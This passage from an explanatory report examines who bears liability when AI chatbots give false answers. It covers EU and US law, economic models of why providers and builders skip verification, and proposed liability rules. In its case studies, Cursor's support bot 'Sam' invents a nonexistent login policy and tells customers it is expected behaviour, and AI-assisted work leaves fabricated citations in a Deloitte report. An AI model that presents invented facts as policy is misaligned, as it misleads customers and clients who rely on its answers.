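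Her argument seems stronger, because the app's task was to report what the leaflet said, and it failed. If the leaflet had said "daily" and the app had repeated it correctly, the case would look much more like the horseradish column. Liability could therefore depend on whether the answer was ungrounded or merely false, but no court has decided this yet.

### Who pays the patient, and who pays in the end

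If a defect in the model made the app defective, the patient can claim the full 100,000 euros from either the builder or the provider. No contract can limit her claim, and an on-screen warning isn't enough to make a defective product safe.

The provider can escape liability if it proves that the defect came from the app's design or the builder's instructions. For example, an instruction to answer in one short sentence might have made the model omit the word "weekly". This defence resembles the American rule on sound components. The Directive also has a defence for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but it would be difficult to use here because researchers have documented for years that models misread documents.

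A builder that has paid the patient may claim against the other liable companies "in accordance with national law". The provider might be able to rely on its liability cap against the builder, because the ban on contractual limits protects only the injured person.

Under one provision of the Directive, a manufacturer may agree not to recover its loss from a small software company that supplied a component. The Directive doesn't expressly bar large model providers from making the same kind of agreement, though a builder could infer that they can't make one. The provision doesn't protect the small company in the methotrexate case, because that company built the product and the large company supplied the component.

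The Directive's rules on evidence could help a builder. If a claim is plausible, the court must order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant doesn't, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that one is likely but would find it excessively difficult to prove, for instance because the technology is complex. The claimant doesn't have to explain how the AI works internally. The defendant may try to rebut the presumption of a defect.

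These rules are meant for injured people, but someone who has taken over an injured person's right can also bring a claim. German law transfers the victim's claim to a joint debtor that has paid, up to the amount it can recover from the others. A German builder could therefore argue that the presumptions apply in its favour too. But a judge might doubt that a software company with its own logs faces the same difficulty as a patient.

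### Late national laws and a withdrawn proposal

The Directive works through national laws, and many countries are late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, as of about August, three of the 27 member states had finished, twelve had drafts, seven were at an early stage, and five had made no known progress. Germany's parliament passed its law on 8 October. Austria's government had still not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December, according to Januschewsky.

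An injured person normally can't enforce a directive against a private company until it has been written into national law. Until then, courts must interpret existing law in line with the Directive as far as they can. The finished national laws may also differ in places. Reed Smith reports that Finland won't allow the defence that nobody could have discovered the defect, and that Finland and Sweden have proposed less demanding wording for the presumption in complex cases.

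The European Commission proposed a second law for claims based on fault, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have helped claimants obtain evidence about high-risk AI and, under certain conditions, required courts to presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. It could have covered financial losses where national law already compensated them, but it wouldn't have given the sofa customer a new right.

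*Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes an October debate in which the European Parliament split over reviving the idea. The Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake", while Arba Kokalari, who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, argued that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. Kokalari's argument is a weak answer for a builder seeking its money back, because the Act doesn't determine which company must reimburse another. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), a podcast from the same month, the Socialist member Brando Benifei discusses how hard it is to assign responsibility along the chain of companies behind an AI product.

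### California's AB 316 and the American bills

Since January 2026, a company that "developed, modified, or used" AI can't defend itself in a California court by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) added this rule to the state's Civil Code. A legislative analysis of the bill gives the example of an AI system that misdiagnoses a patient. Without the rule, the system's maker or user might argue that the system's independence excuses them.

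The rule applies to the provider, the builder and the clinic alike. Each may still dispute what caused the harm and whether it could have foreseen the harm, and may present evidence that another company was at fault. The clinic could argue, for example, that the builder failed to test the app or that the provider released a faulty update. However, DLA Piper warns that a company may not be able to claim that a developer or vendor is *solely* responsible for what its chatbot tells customers.

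California divides the loss through *comparative fault*, not through AB 316. A jury or judge gives each party a percentage of the blame. Suppose the methotrexate patient lives in California and sues for negligence. Her treatment and lost wages come to $60,000 and her pain to $40,000, and the jury puts 70% of the blame on the builder and 30% on the provider.

She can collect all $60,000 of her economic loss from the builder, because California makes each wrongdoer liable for the full amount. For pain, each owes only its own share, so the builder pays $28,000 and the provider $12,000. The builder has then paid $88,000 and can seek $18,000 of it from the provider, subject to their contract.

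Lawmakers have proposed quite different ways to divide liability between developers and deployers. One bill, the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers. Deployers would be liable mainly if they substantially modified a system or intentionally misused it. The bill would also stop developers from unreasonably limiting their liability in contracts with deployers, and this could invalidate a cap like the one in the sofa case.

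Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would put more of the risk on the professional. A developer would be immune from many claims over errors made while a doctor or lawyer was using its product, if it had published documents on how the model works and where it fails. The immunity wouldn't cover recklessness, and it might not cover the methotrexate app, which patients use without a doctor. A Rhode Island bill from the same year would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the AI. None of the three bills had become law by the end of 2025.

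### Proving whose error it was

A builder needs the log described earlier. For a claim against the provider, it should also save the model's reply before its own software edits it, along with the model's exact version number. A general product name isn't enough, because the provider may later use the same name for a newer version.

The builder can then send the saved input to the same version of the model many times, because the answer may vary, and repeat the test with one thing changed at a time. Suppose 40 of 200 answers wrongly tell the patient to take methotrexate daily. If only 2 of 200 are wrong after the builder removes its instruction to answer in one sentence, that instruction explains most of the problem. If removing it makes no difference, but the previous version of the model gets only 2 wrong, the provider's update is the more likely cause.

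| What the record or replay shows | Likely source of the error | Claim against the provider |
|---|---|---|
| The right leaflet never reached the model | The documents or the search | Very weak |
| The raw reply was correct, but the screen was wrong | The builder's software | None |
| The error nearly disappears without the builder's instruction | The instruction | Weak |
| The error appeared with the provider's update | The model | Stronger, unless the builder chose the new version without testing it |
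| Rival models make the same error just as often | A common weakness of current models | Weaker, because it is harder to call this model defective |

Such tests can't settle every dispute. An instruction and a model update may cause an error only when combined, and a court would still have to decide how to split the blame. Leung and colleagues found that even a complete record can leave it unclear which stage was at fault. The builder also has to test soon after the complaint, because providers retire old versions.

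The provider holds some of the most useful evidence. Its internal test results and the complaints it has received from other builders could show that it knew the model confused weekly and daily doses. The builder would need a court order or a contractual right to see them, such as one in the supplier agreement that the AI Act will require for high-risk products. The provider would in turn ask for the builder's tests. If these had revealed the same error before launch, they would prove that the model was at fault, but also that the builder released the app anyway.

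The builder must also decide how long to keep its logs. Under the Directive, the patient has three years to sue from when she knows, or should know, about the damage, the defect and the company responsible. She normally can't sue more than ten years after the product's launch. Old logs could be essential to the builder's claim against the provider, but they contain health data, which EU privacy law doesn't allow a company to keep for longer than it needs.

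## Why would either party skip verification?

A company recovers the cost of a check only if it would otherwise have paid for the false answers. At present, customers bear much of that loss, builders bear some, and providers that only supply a model bear very little. Economists have studied this kind of problem for decades, mostly among drivers, factories and business partners. In their models, two sensible companies can both skip a measure that would save far more than it costs. It is harder to establish whether real companies skip checks for these reasons.

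### Two companies that can each prevent a loss

The standard economic model of accidents has two parties who can each lower the risk, such as a driver and a pedestrian. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, uses *x* for what the injurer spends on care, *y* for what the victim spends, *p*(*x*, *y*) for the probability of an accident and *h* for the harm. The probability falls as either party spends more. The best result for society is the combination with the lowest total cost:

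*x* + *y* + *p*(*x*, *y*)*h*.

For a chatbot, *x* can be the provider's spending on accuracy, *y* the builder's, and the last term the expected loss from false answers. The main difference is that the victim is the customer, not the builder, and the customer can do little to prevent the loss.

Suppose the furniture shop and its software firm act as one company, the builder, and their chatbot now gives 10,000 answers a month. The old returns page is gone, but the model still misreads correct pages, so 400 of those answers are false. Each false answer costs a customer 20 euros, so customers lose 8,000 euros a month. A check would cost the builder 2,000 euros and stop 80% of the false answers. The provider could halve the number of false answers by spending 1,000 euros to improve the model.

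| Monthly cost per builder, including customers' losses | One builder uses the model | Ten builders use it and share the cost of the improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Neither measure | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Improvement only | 5,000 | 4,100 |
| Check only | 3,600 | 3,600 |
| Both | 3,800 | 2,900 |

With a single builder, the check alone is cheapest. It lets through 80 false answers, which cost 1,600 euros. Improving the model as well would save another 800 euros but cost 1,000. If ten builders with the same problem share the cost of the improvement, each pays 100 euros and saves 800, so doing both is cheapest. This holds even with two builders, who would each pay 500 euros.

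An older idea in this field is that only the party who can avoid an accident more cheaply should take care. Shavell notes that this assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. Neither company can do that here. The idea would also mislead a single builder into choosing the improvement, which costs 5 euros for each false answer it prevents, over the check, which costs 6.25 euros. The check prevents 320 false answers and the improvement only 200.

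Liability can lead both parties to take the right amount of care. In Shavell's model, a court that applies a negligence rule makes the injurer pay only if the injurer spent less on care than the court requires. If the court sets that level correctly, the injurer spends exactly that much, because spending less would make it liable and it would gain nothing by spending more. Since the injurer is then not liable, the other party bears the remaining loss and has its own reason to be careful.

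The same reasoning applies to the ten builders. Suppose the provider must pay for the false answers only if it skipped the improvement, and the builders bear every other loss. Even if every builder ran the check, skipping the improvement would save the provider 1,000 euros but make it liable for 16,000, so it improves the model. Each builder then faces a loss of 4,000 euros without the check or a cost of 2,800 with it, so it runs the check.

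But the court has to know what a careful provider would have done and roughly how many errors that would have prevented. Walters couldn't show the first in his Georgia case. Making the provider pay for all the harm would avoid this difficulty, but builders would have no reason to check. In Shavell's model, victims who expect full compensation likewise take no care.

### When customers bear the loss

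If only one misled customer in ten claims the money back, the builder expects to pay 800 euros a month without the check. The check would cost 2,000 euros and leave 160 in claims, so the builder skips it and customers lose the other 7,200 euros. The check prevents 6,400 euros of losses a month, so a builder gains from it only if the builder expects to pay more than 31% of its customers' losses.

A provider that bears none of the loss has no such reason to spend 1,000 euros on the improvement. If all ten builders skip the check, the improvement would save 40,000 euros a month. Customers would keep 36,000 of that and the builders 4,000, so the builders together could easily afford it. But each builder would gain only 400, too little to justify paying for it alone, and would benefit just as much if the others paid. With neither measure in place, the total cost for the ten builders and their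 customers is 80,000 euros a month instead of 29,000.

The figure of one claim in ten is invented, but there are good reasons to expect few claims. Some customers never learn that the answer was false. Shavell points out that for others, a claim would cost more than it recovered. In one of his examples, an accident does harm of 100 and suing costs 200, so the victim doesn't sue. The injurer could almost certainly have prevented the accident by spending 1, but has no reason to do so. If victims were sure to sue, the injurer would take care, and the expected total cost, including lawsuits, would fall from 100 to 4. Moffatt's tribunal fees alone were 125 Canadian dollars, so few people would bring such a claim over 20 euros.

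*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result for companies that can adjust how much they verify. In its model, a company bears a fraction ϑ of the harm its unverified output causes to society. If ϑ is below 1, the company verifies too little, and as ϑ approaches zero, it stops verifying altogether. The paper adds that one company's verification also helps others by producing tools and legal precedents they can use. The company can't charge for that benefit, which gives it another reason to verify less.

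*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies accident economics to the whole AI supply chain. It concludes that when several parties can each reduce a harm, any party that bears none of the loss will tend to invest too little in preventing it. In its example, the person who approves the final step can be held liable, but the designer of the faulty retrieval layer is not. That designer is like a document search service that sells to the shop's software firm and never hears from the shop's customers.

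A company can also be liable for more than it owns, which economists call being *judgment-proof*. Suppose the small company behind the methotrexate app has 30,000 euros in assets, and there is a 5% chance each year that a false answer causes an injury costing 100,000. Checking the app's answers would cost 3,000 euros a year and prevent an expected 5,000 in harm. But the company can't lose more than its 30,000, so checking saves its owners only an expected 1,500 a year. Insurance could change the calculation if the insurer asks about checks before setting its price.

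Companies can also leave out customers' losses simply because of how they keep their accounts. *RADE* (2026), a framework for weighing the value of language model systems against their risks, warns that harm to users disappears from the calculation if a company records only its refunds, fines and legal costs. The builder in the example would record a loss of 800 euros instead of 8,000. *RADE* also advises against counting the full amount of a mistaken refund as a loss, because much of the money has only moved from one party to another.

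Even a negligence rule that works well leaves customers with some losses when neither company was careless. With both measures in place, 40 false answers a month still get through and cost each builder's customers 800 euros. If the companies don't have to pay for these losses, they have little reason to keep the chatbot away from the subjects on which it makes the most mistakes. Shavell calls this an excessive *level of activity*, which he distinguishes from too little care.

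### When the two companies share the loss

Sharing the whole loss between the two companies usually isn't enough to make both take care when an outsider can see only their joint result and not what each one did. Holmstrom (1982) explains why in *Moral Hazard in Teams*.

Border lays out the assumptions in the lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams*. The joint result in money is *R*. Member *i* puts in effort *aᵢ*, at a cost to that member of *vᵢ*(*aᵢ*), and receives a share *sᵢ*(*R*). The shares add up to *R*, a condition called *budget balance*.

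For the team as a whole, a member should work harder until the last bit of effort costs as much as it adds to the result:

∂*R*/∂*aᵢ* = *vᵢ*′(*aᵢ*).

But the member receives only part of what that effort adds, and so stops when

*sᵢ*′(*R*) × ∂*R*/∂*aᵢ* = *vᵢ*′(*aᵢ*).

The two conditions match only if *sᵢ*′(*R*) is 1, which means that the member receives all of any extra euro. This would have to hold for every member, but the shares have to add up to *R*. The team can therefore pay out each extra euro only once, so at least one member does too little.

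Sharing the loss creates the same problem. In the example with one builder, suppose each company pays half of the customers' losses and the full cost of its own measure.

| | Provider improves the model | Provider doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **Builder checks** | Builder pays 2,400, provider 1,400 | Builder pays 2,800, provider 800 |
| **Builder doesn't check** | Builder pays 2,000, provider 3,000 | Builder pays 4,000, provider 4,000 |

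Each company saves money by checking the facts if the other doesn't, but wastes money if the other checks them too. If each expects the other to check, neither does, and each loses 4,000 euros. This is probably the simplest explanation of how a false answer can get past two companies that both stand to lose from it.

With ten builders and the same equal split, the provider always improves the model, because it pays half of everyone's losses. Each builder's check then prevents only 3,200 euros of losses. The builder's half of that is 1,600 euros, less than the 2,000 the check costs, so the builder drops the check. As a result, each product lets through 200 false answers a month, up from 80 before the model improved, and the total cost per builder rises from 3,600 euros to 4,100.

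In this example, a different split of the losses would solve the problem. If the builders paid 75% and the provider 25%, both measures would be worth buying. A split can solve the problem only because each measure is all or nothing. If a builder could choose how thoroughly to check, it would stop too early even at 75%, as Holmstrom's argument predicts.

Holmstrom's own solution is to bring in an outsider so that the payments can add up to more or less than the result. For example, each company could owe the full 20 euros for a false answer, and the outsider would keep what the customer doesn't need. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) shows that such schemes don't generally produce the best result if the members dislike risk.

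Shavell's negligence rule avoids the problem because the court looks at what each party did as well as the outcome, but that is often difficult with AI products. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that harms can be hard to trace to particular design choices, partly because companies don't publish full information about how they manage risks. In the chatbot's case, good logs would show more of what each company did, as Shavell's model requires, but the customer and the court see only the false answer unless the companies produce them.

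### When a rule for builders backfires

Providers and builders also share revenue, which creates a similar problem before anything goes wrong. *Fine-Tuning Games* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2023) describes a deal in which the companies first agree that the provider will receive a share δ of the revenue and the builder the rest. The provider then brings the model to performance level α₀, and the builder adapts it to reach α₁. In the simplest version, revenue equals α₁, the provider spends α₀² and the builder spends (α₁ − α₀)².

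The builder receives 1 − δ for each further unit of performance, so it stops after adding (1 − δ)/2. For the same reason, the provider stops at δ/2. The finished product's performance is therefore 1/2 however they divide the revenue. A single company that did both jobs would keep all the revenue, so it would contribute 1/2 at each step and reach 1.

When there are many builders, Laufer and colleagues find three kinds of behaviour. *Contributors* improve the model before selling it, *free-riders* sell it as it is, and *abstainers* don't use it. A builder free-rides if the unimproved product is profitable and improving it would cost more than the builder's share of the extra revenue. A software firm that connected the shop's chatbot to a rented model without adapting or testing it would be close to a free-rider.

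"Performance" in this model means whatever increases revenue. If buyers can't tell an accurate chatbot from an inaccurate one, neither company in this model has a reason to make it more accurate, because doing so wouldn't increase revenue.

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds a regulator who sets a minimum level of safety. In the simplest version, safety replaces performance and the costs stay the same. If the companies share revenue equally and there is no minimum, each contributes 0.25, for a total safety level of 0.5, and makes a profit of 0.1875.

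Now the regulator requires the builder to deliver safety of at least 0.49, slightly below the product's current 0.5. The provider realises that the builder will have to reach 0.49 even if the provider contributes nothing, so it stops investing, and safety falls to 0.49. The provider still receives half the revenue, and its profit rises to 0.245. The builder does all the safety work and is left with a profit of 0.0049, barely enough to stay in business.

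That drop is small, but the same formulas give larger ones. With an equal split, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.5 lowers safety to that minimum, so a badly chosen rule could reduce it by almost a quarter. Laufer and colleagues prove that whenever both companies receive part of the revenue, some weak rule for the builder lowers safety. In an example with three builders, such a rule lowered safety for two of them.

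Binding both companies can have the opposite effect. If the provider must reach 0.5 and the builder must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. A promise alone wouldn't achieve this, because the builder moves last and would earn more by doing less than it promised.

The EU AI Act's accuracy rule for credit scoring has some of the features that cause the problem, because it binds the builder and mainly requires the model provider to supply information. But a real provider would lose business by cutting back, because it sells the same model to many builders who are outside that rule and still want the model to improve. The Act also gives no figure that a provider could treat as the minimum accuracy its customers must reach.

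The backfiring effect doesn't occur in a newer model, from Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026). It has one provider and several competing builders, such as travel agencies with chatbots. A chatbot might damage its agency's reputation by giving unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. Only the agencies suffer such damage, but a safer AI model is worth more to them, so the provider can charge more for it and has a reason to invest in safety even without liability.

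The provider may still invest too little, because bargaining gives it only part of the value it creates. The agencies would jointly gain from paying it to do more, but they negotiate fees separately and don't end up making that payment. Competition, however, generally pushes the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profit.

In Tsoy's model, builders also invest less when the provider invests more, but never by so much that total safety falls. In the earlier example, however, a better model led to more false answers. The results differ because Tsoy's builders invest by collecting training data, which they can reduce gradually, while the shop's check is either on or off. A builder that can lower a check's sensitivity or review a smaller sample is closer to Tsoy's case, while a small firm deciding whether to buy a check at all is closer to the example.

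Tsoy also considers making the provider liable for accidents and finds that this changes little, because the provider passes the cost on through its fees. That finding assumes that the agencies already pay for accidents. Tsoy's main measure of welfare also leaves out the losses that customers bear themselves, which are the reason the shop's builder skipped its check.

*The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) studies one provider and two competing builders. It finds that policies encouraging builders to compete on quality always benefit consumers and raise the provider's profit, but lower the builders' profits. Builders may therefore resist such policies even when their customers would gain. Builders can also compete on accuracy only if buyers know which chatbot is more accurate, and a furniture shop usually can't find out before it signs a contract.

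### Evidence for the motives

The cost of checking is easy to document, and it is sometimes a good reason to skip a check. If a check wrongly blocks 3% of good answers, the busy chatbot withholds 288 of them a month. If each one costs the shop 5 euros in staff time or lost sales, the monthly cost of the check rises from 2,000 euros to 3,440. With ten builders, the cheapest option would then be to improve the model and skip the check, at 4,100 euros per builder, compared with 4,370 for doing both. These figures include every customer's loss, so a builder that skipped the check would be making the right choice for everyone.

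Checks also make customers wait. Many chatbots show a reply while the model is still writing it, but a groundedness check can't evaluate a claim until the claim is complete. A builder that wants to block bad replies therefore has to delay at least part of the text.

Providers have a similar reason to avoid models that often decline to answer. Most of the popular tests reward guessing, as Kalai and colleagues showed, and a customer who keeps reading "I don't know" may switch to a rival. These incentives don't show that any provider knowingly released a less accurate model to rank higher.

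There is even less evidence that companies skip checks because they trust each other's. Providers tell builders in their terms to evaluate outputs, but they also advertise fewer hallucinations in their announcements. A busy builder might take the advertising as a reason to test less, but no well-known case documents a builder reasoning this way. The argument about small companies without assets also rests mainly on theory, because companies that close after a large claim rarely explain how they decided what to check.

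OpenAI and Anthropic both advertise lower hallucination rates in new models. This contradicts the simplest version of the theory, in which a provider cares only about liability and so spends nothing on accuracy. Tsoy's explanation, that builders pay more for a better model, fits this behaviour better.

### Cursor's support bot

In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI programming assistant made by Anysphere, found that switching between devices logged them out. Those who wrote to customer support received an email from "Sam", a bot. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025) recounts that Sam called the logouts "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The policy did not exist, but according to the technology site eWeek, one such email described "one device per subscription" as a security feature.

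The story spread on the forums Hacker News and Reddit, and some users said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Anysphere's co-founder Michael Truell apologised for an "incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot" and said the company was investigating a bug that logged people out.

These facts show that a false answer reached customers, but not whether Anysphere had a check that failed or had none, or whether it had decided that one would cost too much. A groundedness check should have caught the invented rule if the bot had been working from the company's real policies, but nobody has published which documents it received.

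The model provider's role is even less clear. The AI Incident Database, a public record of harm involving AI, lists the developer of the underlying language model as unknown. The provider might have warned Anysphere about this kind of error, or it might never have heard about the email. Either way, the public criticism fell on Cursor.

### Deloitte Australia's refunded report

The Deloitte case is much better documented because the client, a government department, had to release its letters. In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm to review a system that penalizes people on welfare. The contract was worth about 440,000 Australian dollars, and Deloitte's final report was dated July 2025.

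The report Deloitte wrote for DEWR contained false references and an invented quotation from a court judgment. An Associated Press story in Newsday (2025) credits Chris Rudge, a Sydney University researcher in health and welfare law, with raising the alarm. According to DEWR's *Documents released under FOI* (2025), a journalist sent the department a list of works that didn't exist on 22 August, and the department asked Deloitte for an answer the same day. Both Deloitte and the department had therefore missed the false references before the department accepted the report.

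The department had approved specific AI tools for analysing computer code. Deloitte's staff also used AI to summarise a legal case and to complete and format citations. HCAMag's *Deloitte's AI mess just got worse*, an article for human resources managers, quotes a letter in which Deloitte named the tools as ChatGPT and MyAssist. Deloitte confirmed that the tools had probably contributed to the errors.

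The letters also show how little a client can see of a consultant's work. On 2 September, Deloitte told Australia's finance department that it had informed its client, DEWR, of the cause of the errors. DEWR replied six days later that nobody had told it about the use of generative AI, and Deloitte corrected its statement on 12 September. DEWR also noted that Deloitte had admitted breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use.

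In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) took responsibility for the fact that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", but did not say why. Plausible reasons are that the staff were short of time, trusted the software or assumed a colleague would check the references, but these are inferences.

Comparing the effort of checking with the loss from an error doesn't explain this case well. Looking up whether a book exists takes minutes, while the department demanded A$97,587.11 back, about 22% of the contract. CFO Dive, a publication for finance executives, confirmed that Deloitte had refunded more than A$97,000. The economic models treat each company as a single decision-maker, but in a large firm one employee can save an hour by skipping a check while the firm bears the loss. Holmstrom's argument about teams may apply inside Deloitte as well as between companies.

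### Reputation and large customers

Reputation can make a check worthwhile even if few customers claim compensation. In the example where one customer in ten claims, each false answer costs the builder 2 euros on average. If it also costs more than 4.25 euros in lost business, the check pays for itself. A subscription company could lose that much if one misled customer in a hundred cancelled a contract worth 425 euros.

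Fear of losing its reputation gives a company a reason to verify only if someone is likely to recognise a false answer and tell others. Cursor's users were programmers who compared their experiences on public forums, and any academic in the field could check Deloitte's references. A person who receives a false but plausible answer about medicine may never connect it with what happens later. Reputation also puts less pressure on the model provider, especially when the public doesn't know which model the product uses.

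Amiram Shachar, who runs the security company Upwind, told Goldman that after complaints about its chatbot's hallucinations, the payment company Klarna reversed a plan to replace all its human support agents. Amr Awadallah, the head of Vectara, said businesses want AI agents to save labour costs but are "extremely worried" about a single damaging incident. Vectara sells tools against hallucination, so he benefits from that worry, but the worry is a plausible reason for a company to pay for checks.

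Large customers can demand checks before anything goes wrong. After the Deloitte case, Australian officials told major consulting firms that they would have to disclose where they had used generative AI on government contracts, according to HCAMag. Some agencies began writing such clauses into their contracts. With disclosure, the client knows which parts of the work to check, though the references in them may still be unverified. The department could also demand its final payment back because it had tied that payment to a report of professional quality. A furniture shop could ask its software firm for similar terms, but it would have far less money to withhold.

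## Which arrangements would put the check where it works best?

The furniture shop can't press its suppliers as the Australian government pressed Deloitte. If those suppliers are to check more, the law, the market or an insurer has to give them a reason. There are five main proposals, and each suits some errors better than others. Three errors at the shop bring out the differences:

- **An invented claim.** The chatbot promises free collection, which no page mentions, and the customer has to pay a carrier 60 euros.
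- **An outdated page.** The chatbot correctly repeats the old page's 60 days to a customer who has only 30.
- **A change after an update.** The shop's pages are right, and the chatbot used to read them correctly. Then the provider updates the model, and the chatbot starts giving ordinary customers the club's 60 days.

### Make the deployer answer for everything

The simplest rule treats an AI as the agent of whoever deploys it. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?*, argue for it by comparing AI with human staff. A company is liable for mistakes in the summaries its writers produce and must honour contracts its agents sign. If software doing the same jobs freed the company from liability, the company would have a reason to replace people even where the software did worse.

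Under this rule the shop would pay for all three errors, and the customer wouldn't have to find out which company caused hers. That works well for the outdated page, which the shop can delete in a minute. But the shop would also pay for the invented claim and the update, which it can't fix. It would have to rely on its software firm to catch them, and the firm would rarely recover anything from the provider.

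*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) explains a weakness in comparing a model to an employee of its developer. An employer pays for wrongs that its employees commit, so a court would first have to decide whether the model had done something wrong. Suppose someone asks a model whether a mushroom is edible and gets a false "yes". A model that made up the answer resembles an adviser who invents facts. But if the model took the answer from a bad database that its developer had connected, it may have been as careful as anyone could be in its position. The developer would then escape this kind of liability, even though it supplied the database.

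The shop's outdated page raises the same problem. An employee who reads out the shop's own returns page isn't careless, so a rule that copied employment law exactly would cover the free collection but might not cover the 60 days.

Comparing a model's error rate with that of human professionals doesn't help much either. Ramakrishnan points out that once nearly all doctors use the same diagnostic model, their error rate will match the model's, so no patient could show that the model fell below the doctors' standard.

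Courts could treat the model's answer as the company's own statement, without asking whether the model was careless. The Hamm court did this with the beauty clinic, and it works for all three errors. Ramakrishnan prefers to ask whether the company itself was negligent, but would add a rule for malfunctions. If a model clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. This would help people like Walters, who can't see how the company trained its model.

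The rule could also make some products too expensive to run. Schneier and Sanders acknowledge that AI lawyers and doctors might not be profitable if companies had to take responsibility for what these products say, and write that they are "OK with this outcome". They calculate that Google's AI Overviews produce 16,000 erroneous summaries a second, based on an error rate of about 10% and more than 5 trillion searches a year. That figure is too high because it assumes that every search produces an overview, and Schneier and Sanders say most of the errors are harmless. But careful companies would withdraw products too. A small shop might switch off a good chatbot because one bad model update could cost more than the chatbot saves.

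Courts have come closer to this proposal than to any other. In the clinic's case, it had an effect even before the judgment. After the warning letter, the company switched its chatbot off and had it changed.

### Charge whoever could have prevented the error most cheaply

In 1970 the American legal scholar Guido Calabresi proposed placing the cost of accidents on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have prevented them at the lowest cost. Two years later, he and Jon Hirschoff proposed a more practical test. A court can ask which party was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of preventing them and act on the result, without having to work out those costs itself.

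*Mapping AI Policy* (2026), a working paper from the Institute for Law & AI, shows how hard it can be to pick the party best placed to prevent an error. When a user relies on false medical information from an AI system, the developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added safeguards, the platform that spread the answer could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. For hallucinations, the paper suggests that developers and deployers may be best placed to invest in prevention, but this leaves open which of the two should pay.

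Other writers do choose between the two, but they disagree. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that a securities firm using a general AI model is far more likely than the model's developer to be good at avoiding breaches of securities law, because the firm may have a whole team for that. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, cites studies that tend to favour holding the developer liable, especially when the model acts more independently or the developer knows much more about it than the operator does. Trout includes the health law scholars Price and Cohen among those who reached this conclusion, but *Mapping AI Policy* quotes them saying that neither the developer nor the hospital is "precisely in position to be the cheapest cost avoider".

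The writers disagree partly because they have different errors in mind. Responsibility for the outdated page clearly falls to the furniture shop, since only the shop knows its policy and deleting a page takes almost no effort. Responsibility for the invented claim is harder to assign, because the provider could train the model better and the software firm could run a groundedness check, and either might be cheaper.

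Both the provider and the builder need to test the update. If a builder takes five hours to review 300 test answers, and 1,000 builders use the model, together they spend 5,000 hours on each update. The provider could find the most common faults once for everybody, but its tests wouldn't include the shop's club rule. The arrangement that takes the least work is probably for the provider to test general tasks and announce the change, and for each builder to test its own questions. A rule that makes only one company responsible can't easily require both to do this.

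The rule also depends on good records. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI*, a theoretical study of AI that acts as a doctor, finds that charging the AI for its own errors works as intended in accident law if the record separates those errors from the patient's failure to follow instructions and from the natural course of the disease. If the record is too coarse, the payment that makes the AI more careful also insures patients against the results of their own behaviour. Similarly, if a shop kept no logs, a court couldn't tell whether the AI had misread a page or the page was out of date.

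Juries may not divide blame according to the cost of prevention either. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) found that mock jurors shifted blame from the company behind a generative AI system to the person using it. Users usually have less money, so victims might not receive all the compensation they are legally owed. The paper proposes letting a victim collect the full amount from any negligent company or user, with the negligent parties then dividing the bill among themselves. Its results suggested that jurors were unlikely to find an innocent company at fault just to make sure somebody could pay. The paper acknowledges that this rule could burden small developers and deployers and slow them down, but argues that the stronger incentives justify it.

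Even choosing the right party may make less difference than it seems to. If the law put the cost on the provider, Tsoy's model suggests that builders would pay it through higher fees. The proposal is also largely untested on AI. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, no jurisdiction has yet deliberately allocated liability for failures in each layer of an AI system.

### Publish error rates and announce changes

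A third approach would give builders the information they need to check. In 2019 Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that developers publish a short "model card" with each model, showing how well it performs under different conditions. Large providers now publish long documents of this kind, but they mostly choose for themselves which tests to include. The EU requires providers to give builders documentation, but error rates aren't on the list of what it must contain.

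For factual accuracy, a stricter version would require the provider to report an error rate for each type of task, such as recalling facts, copying figures from a document or applying a rule that has exceptions. The provider would also have to announce each update in advance, with the new rates beside the old ones. Suppose a notice showed that mistakes on rules with exceptions had risen from 2% to 5%. If 3,000 of the chatbot's 10,000 annual answers involved the club rule, the software firm could expect about 90 more mistakes a year. The firm could then stay on the old version, strengthen its check or rewrite the page.

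This suits the update best. Published rates would also help the firm choose a model that makes up less, but they would not help with the old page, because a model that repeats the page faithfully passes the test.

Liability could give providers a reason to share such information. In *Locating Liability for Medical AI*, Price and Cohen (2023) propose making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries that happen within them, including those involving AI. If the developer withheld the information a hospital needed to adapt and monitor the AI, liability would shift to the developer. In the shop example, the provider would pay for the extra mistakes if it had changed the model without notice, and the firm would pay if it had ignored the notice.

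Price and Cohen also note that the performance of medical AI varies substantially from place to place. A published rate therefore can't replace a test on the builder's own documents.

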